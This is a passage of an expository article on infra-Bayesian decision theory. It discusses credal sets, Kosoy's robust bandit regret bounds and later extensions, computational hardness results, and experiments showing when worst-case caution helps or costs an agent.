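It can also represent prices that Forecaster declines to quote. Forecaster may trade tickets on red at a third of their payoff and offer no tickets on black alone, whether Forecaster knows exactly how many balls are black or has never thought about it. The proportion of black to yellow among the balls drawn cannot count against such a forecast. Declining to quote a price also does not mean advising anyone to expect the worst.

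It can also represent freedom left to Reality. Suppose an opponent replaces the sixty black and yellow balls before each draw, after hearing which colour the player has bet on. Past frequencies of black then don't help predict the next draw, and the opponent will try to bring about the worst case. Tossing a coin to choose a colour helps only if the opponent has to act before seeing how it lands. Kosoy's mathematics includes such an opponent, but mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are too hard to model.

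Shafer and Vovk's prices are good for testing. If 150 of 300 draws are red, a Skeptic who suspected a frequency of one half, and bet accordingly at the price of $\tfrac13$, will have multiplied the initial capital by about 47 million. But the prices don't determine whether to choose a free \$1 ticket on red or one on black. The difference in value between the two tickets has a lower price of $-\tfrac13$ and an upper price of $\tfrac13$, so either could be worth more.

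The Knightian rules, by contrast, specify how a person should choose once she has a set of distributions, but usually not when she should abandon it. Their axioms concern preferences among gambles, so someone who still gives red a probability of exactly one third after those 300 draws violates none of them. Ordinary conditioning rarely helps, since it keeps distributions that predicted badly.

### Learning a model and planning for its worst case

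In infra-Bayesian learning, an agent starts with a list of incomplete models, tests them against the data to reject some of them, and chooses actions by their worst-case expectation within a model. Kosoy studies this in multi-armed bandits, where in each round the agent chooses an action, called an arm, and sees an outcome that determines its reward. In the usual version, each arm has a fixed but unknown reward distribution. In Kosoy's version, a hypothesis $H$ gives each arm $x$ a credal set $H(x)$, and Reality may draw the outcome from any distribution in that set, with a choice that can depend on everything that has happened so far.

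In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent sets the timing of a town's traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but they divide the trips between the two unpredictably. The agent can learn the average total but must be ready for any division of it. As with the black and yellow balls, only the total has a price.

Kosoy measures the agent's regret over $N$ rounds against a rival who knows the correct hypothesis but not what Reality will choose:

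$$N\,\max_x\min_{P\in H(x)}E_P[r]\;-\;\min_{\text{Reality}}E\Bigl[\sum_{n=1}^N r_n\Bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward and the second minimum is over everything that $H$ permits Reality to do. This is a weaker standard than in adversarial bandits, where the agent competes with the best single arm in hindsight. In return, the reward need not vary in any regular way from one arm to the next.

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. Among the hypotheses that the data have not excluded, it selects the one with the best guaranteed reward and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. Once the average outcome allows a substantial narrowing of the list, it drops the hypotheses that fit badly and selects again. If one of the original hypotheses is correct, then up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with $N$, the regret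 is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N .$$

Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations that define a credal set, and $R$ depends on how the hypotheses are scaled. $S$ is small when the set of solutions to those equations barely touches the edge of the set of possible outcomes. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret is about a tenth as large.

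The theorem requires each credal set to come from linear equations for the average outcome. Kosoy found that even simple bandits often have poor regret bounds when their hypotheses are instead inequalities on the expected reward, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7".

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to general convex sets, calling the models "robust". For the linear bandits above, they reduce the factor $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. They also cover tasks where each episode has $L$ steps in a world with $m$ states and $k$ actions. Their bound on regret over $T$ episodes is of order $L\sqrt{m^3kT}$, again ignoring logarithms, while the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 1,000 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret falls by a factor of about 32, compared with 10 for the old one. Unlike the earlier work,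 the new result assumes a limit on the total reward in an episode.

Their method learns through a betting market with a bettor for each model, much like the gamblers in Kosoy's convergence proof. Here the odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so a true model's bettor cannot keep profiting and the forecasts cannot stay far from that model. With 1,000 models, there is a 99 per cent chance that the squared distances between the forecasts and a true model total at most about 12.2, however many rounds there are. Kosoy's convergence theorem covered infinitely many models but gave no such bound.

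Accurate learning is not enough for good decisions, because a model leaves some things open. Suppose that under a true model an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. If the arm actually pays 0.8 and the forecasts stay at 0.9, they agree with the model but are too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

An agent that plans for the worst can still benefit when Reality is friendly. Several models on the list may be true at once, some more informative than others. An agent with low regret against every true model must earn, on average, about as much as the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

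### How hard the computation is

These regret bounds do not guarantee a limit on computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a case where a polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations.

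Their first algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid for a fixed number of rounds, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome fell outside it. This gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Using the authors' notes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found how to improve this to $\sqrt T$ by ending each block of rounds as soon as the evidence justifies an update.

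Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions on a finite set. A fast general algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is an obstacle for forecasting, where there is usually a finite list of outcomes. The problem is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

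### When caution is expensive

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In one experiment, Reality chose the chance of a reward anew each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always played arm 2, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents could do worse, but only because Aryal and colleagues gave them priors concentrated on one corner of the permitted range. They acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led a Bayesian agent to play arm 2.

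Their trap experiment is more informative. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The reported figures imply a chance of 1 per cent and runs of 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on the world being risky, whereas the Bayesian agents start with one. For Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward, the results were:

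| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped when the Bayesian prior was badly wrong, and made no difference when the prior correctly favoured risk. When nearly all the worlds were safe, caution raised the median regret about a hundredfold. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls out of 100. The agent hardly ever tried the better arm, so it could not discover that the arm was safe.

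Choosing by the worst case is harmless when the payoff depends only on quantities that the model prices exactly, as in a bet on the copies, or when the same option is best under every distribution in the set. It leads to a poor choice when the set allows for an unlikely disaster that would affect only the option that is otherwise best.

The loss also depends on how the agent groups its hypotheses. Here, the agent put the safe and risky worlds into one set and planned for the worse of them. An optimistic learner like Kosoy's could list them as separate hypotheses and would then start with the arm that has the higher payoff. In a safe world it would soon benefit from this choice, but in a risky one the first catastrophe would come after about 100 pulls of that arm on average, with an expected loss of 9.6 per pull.
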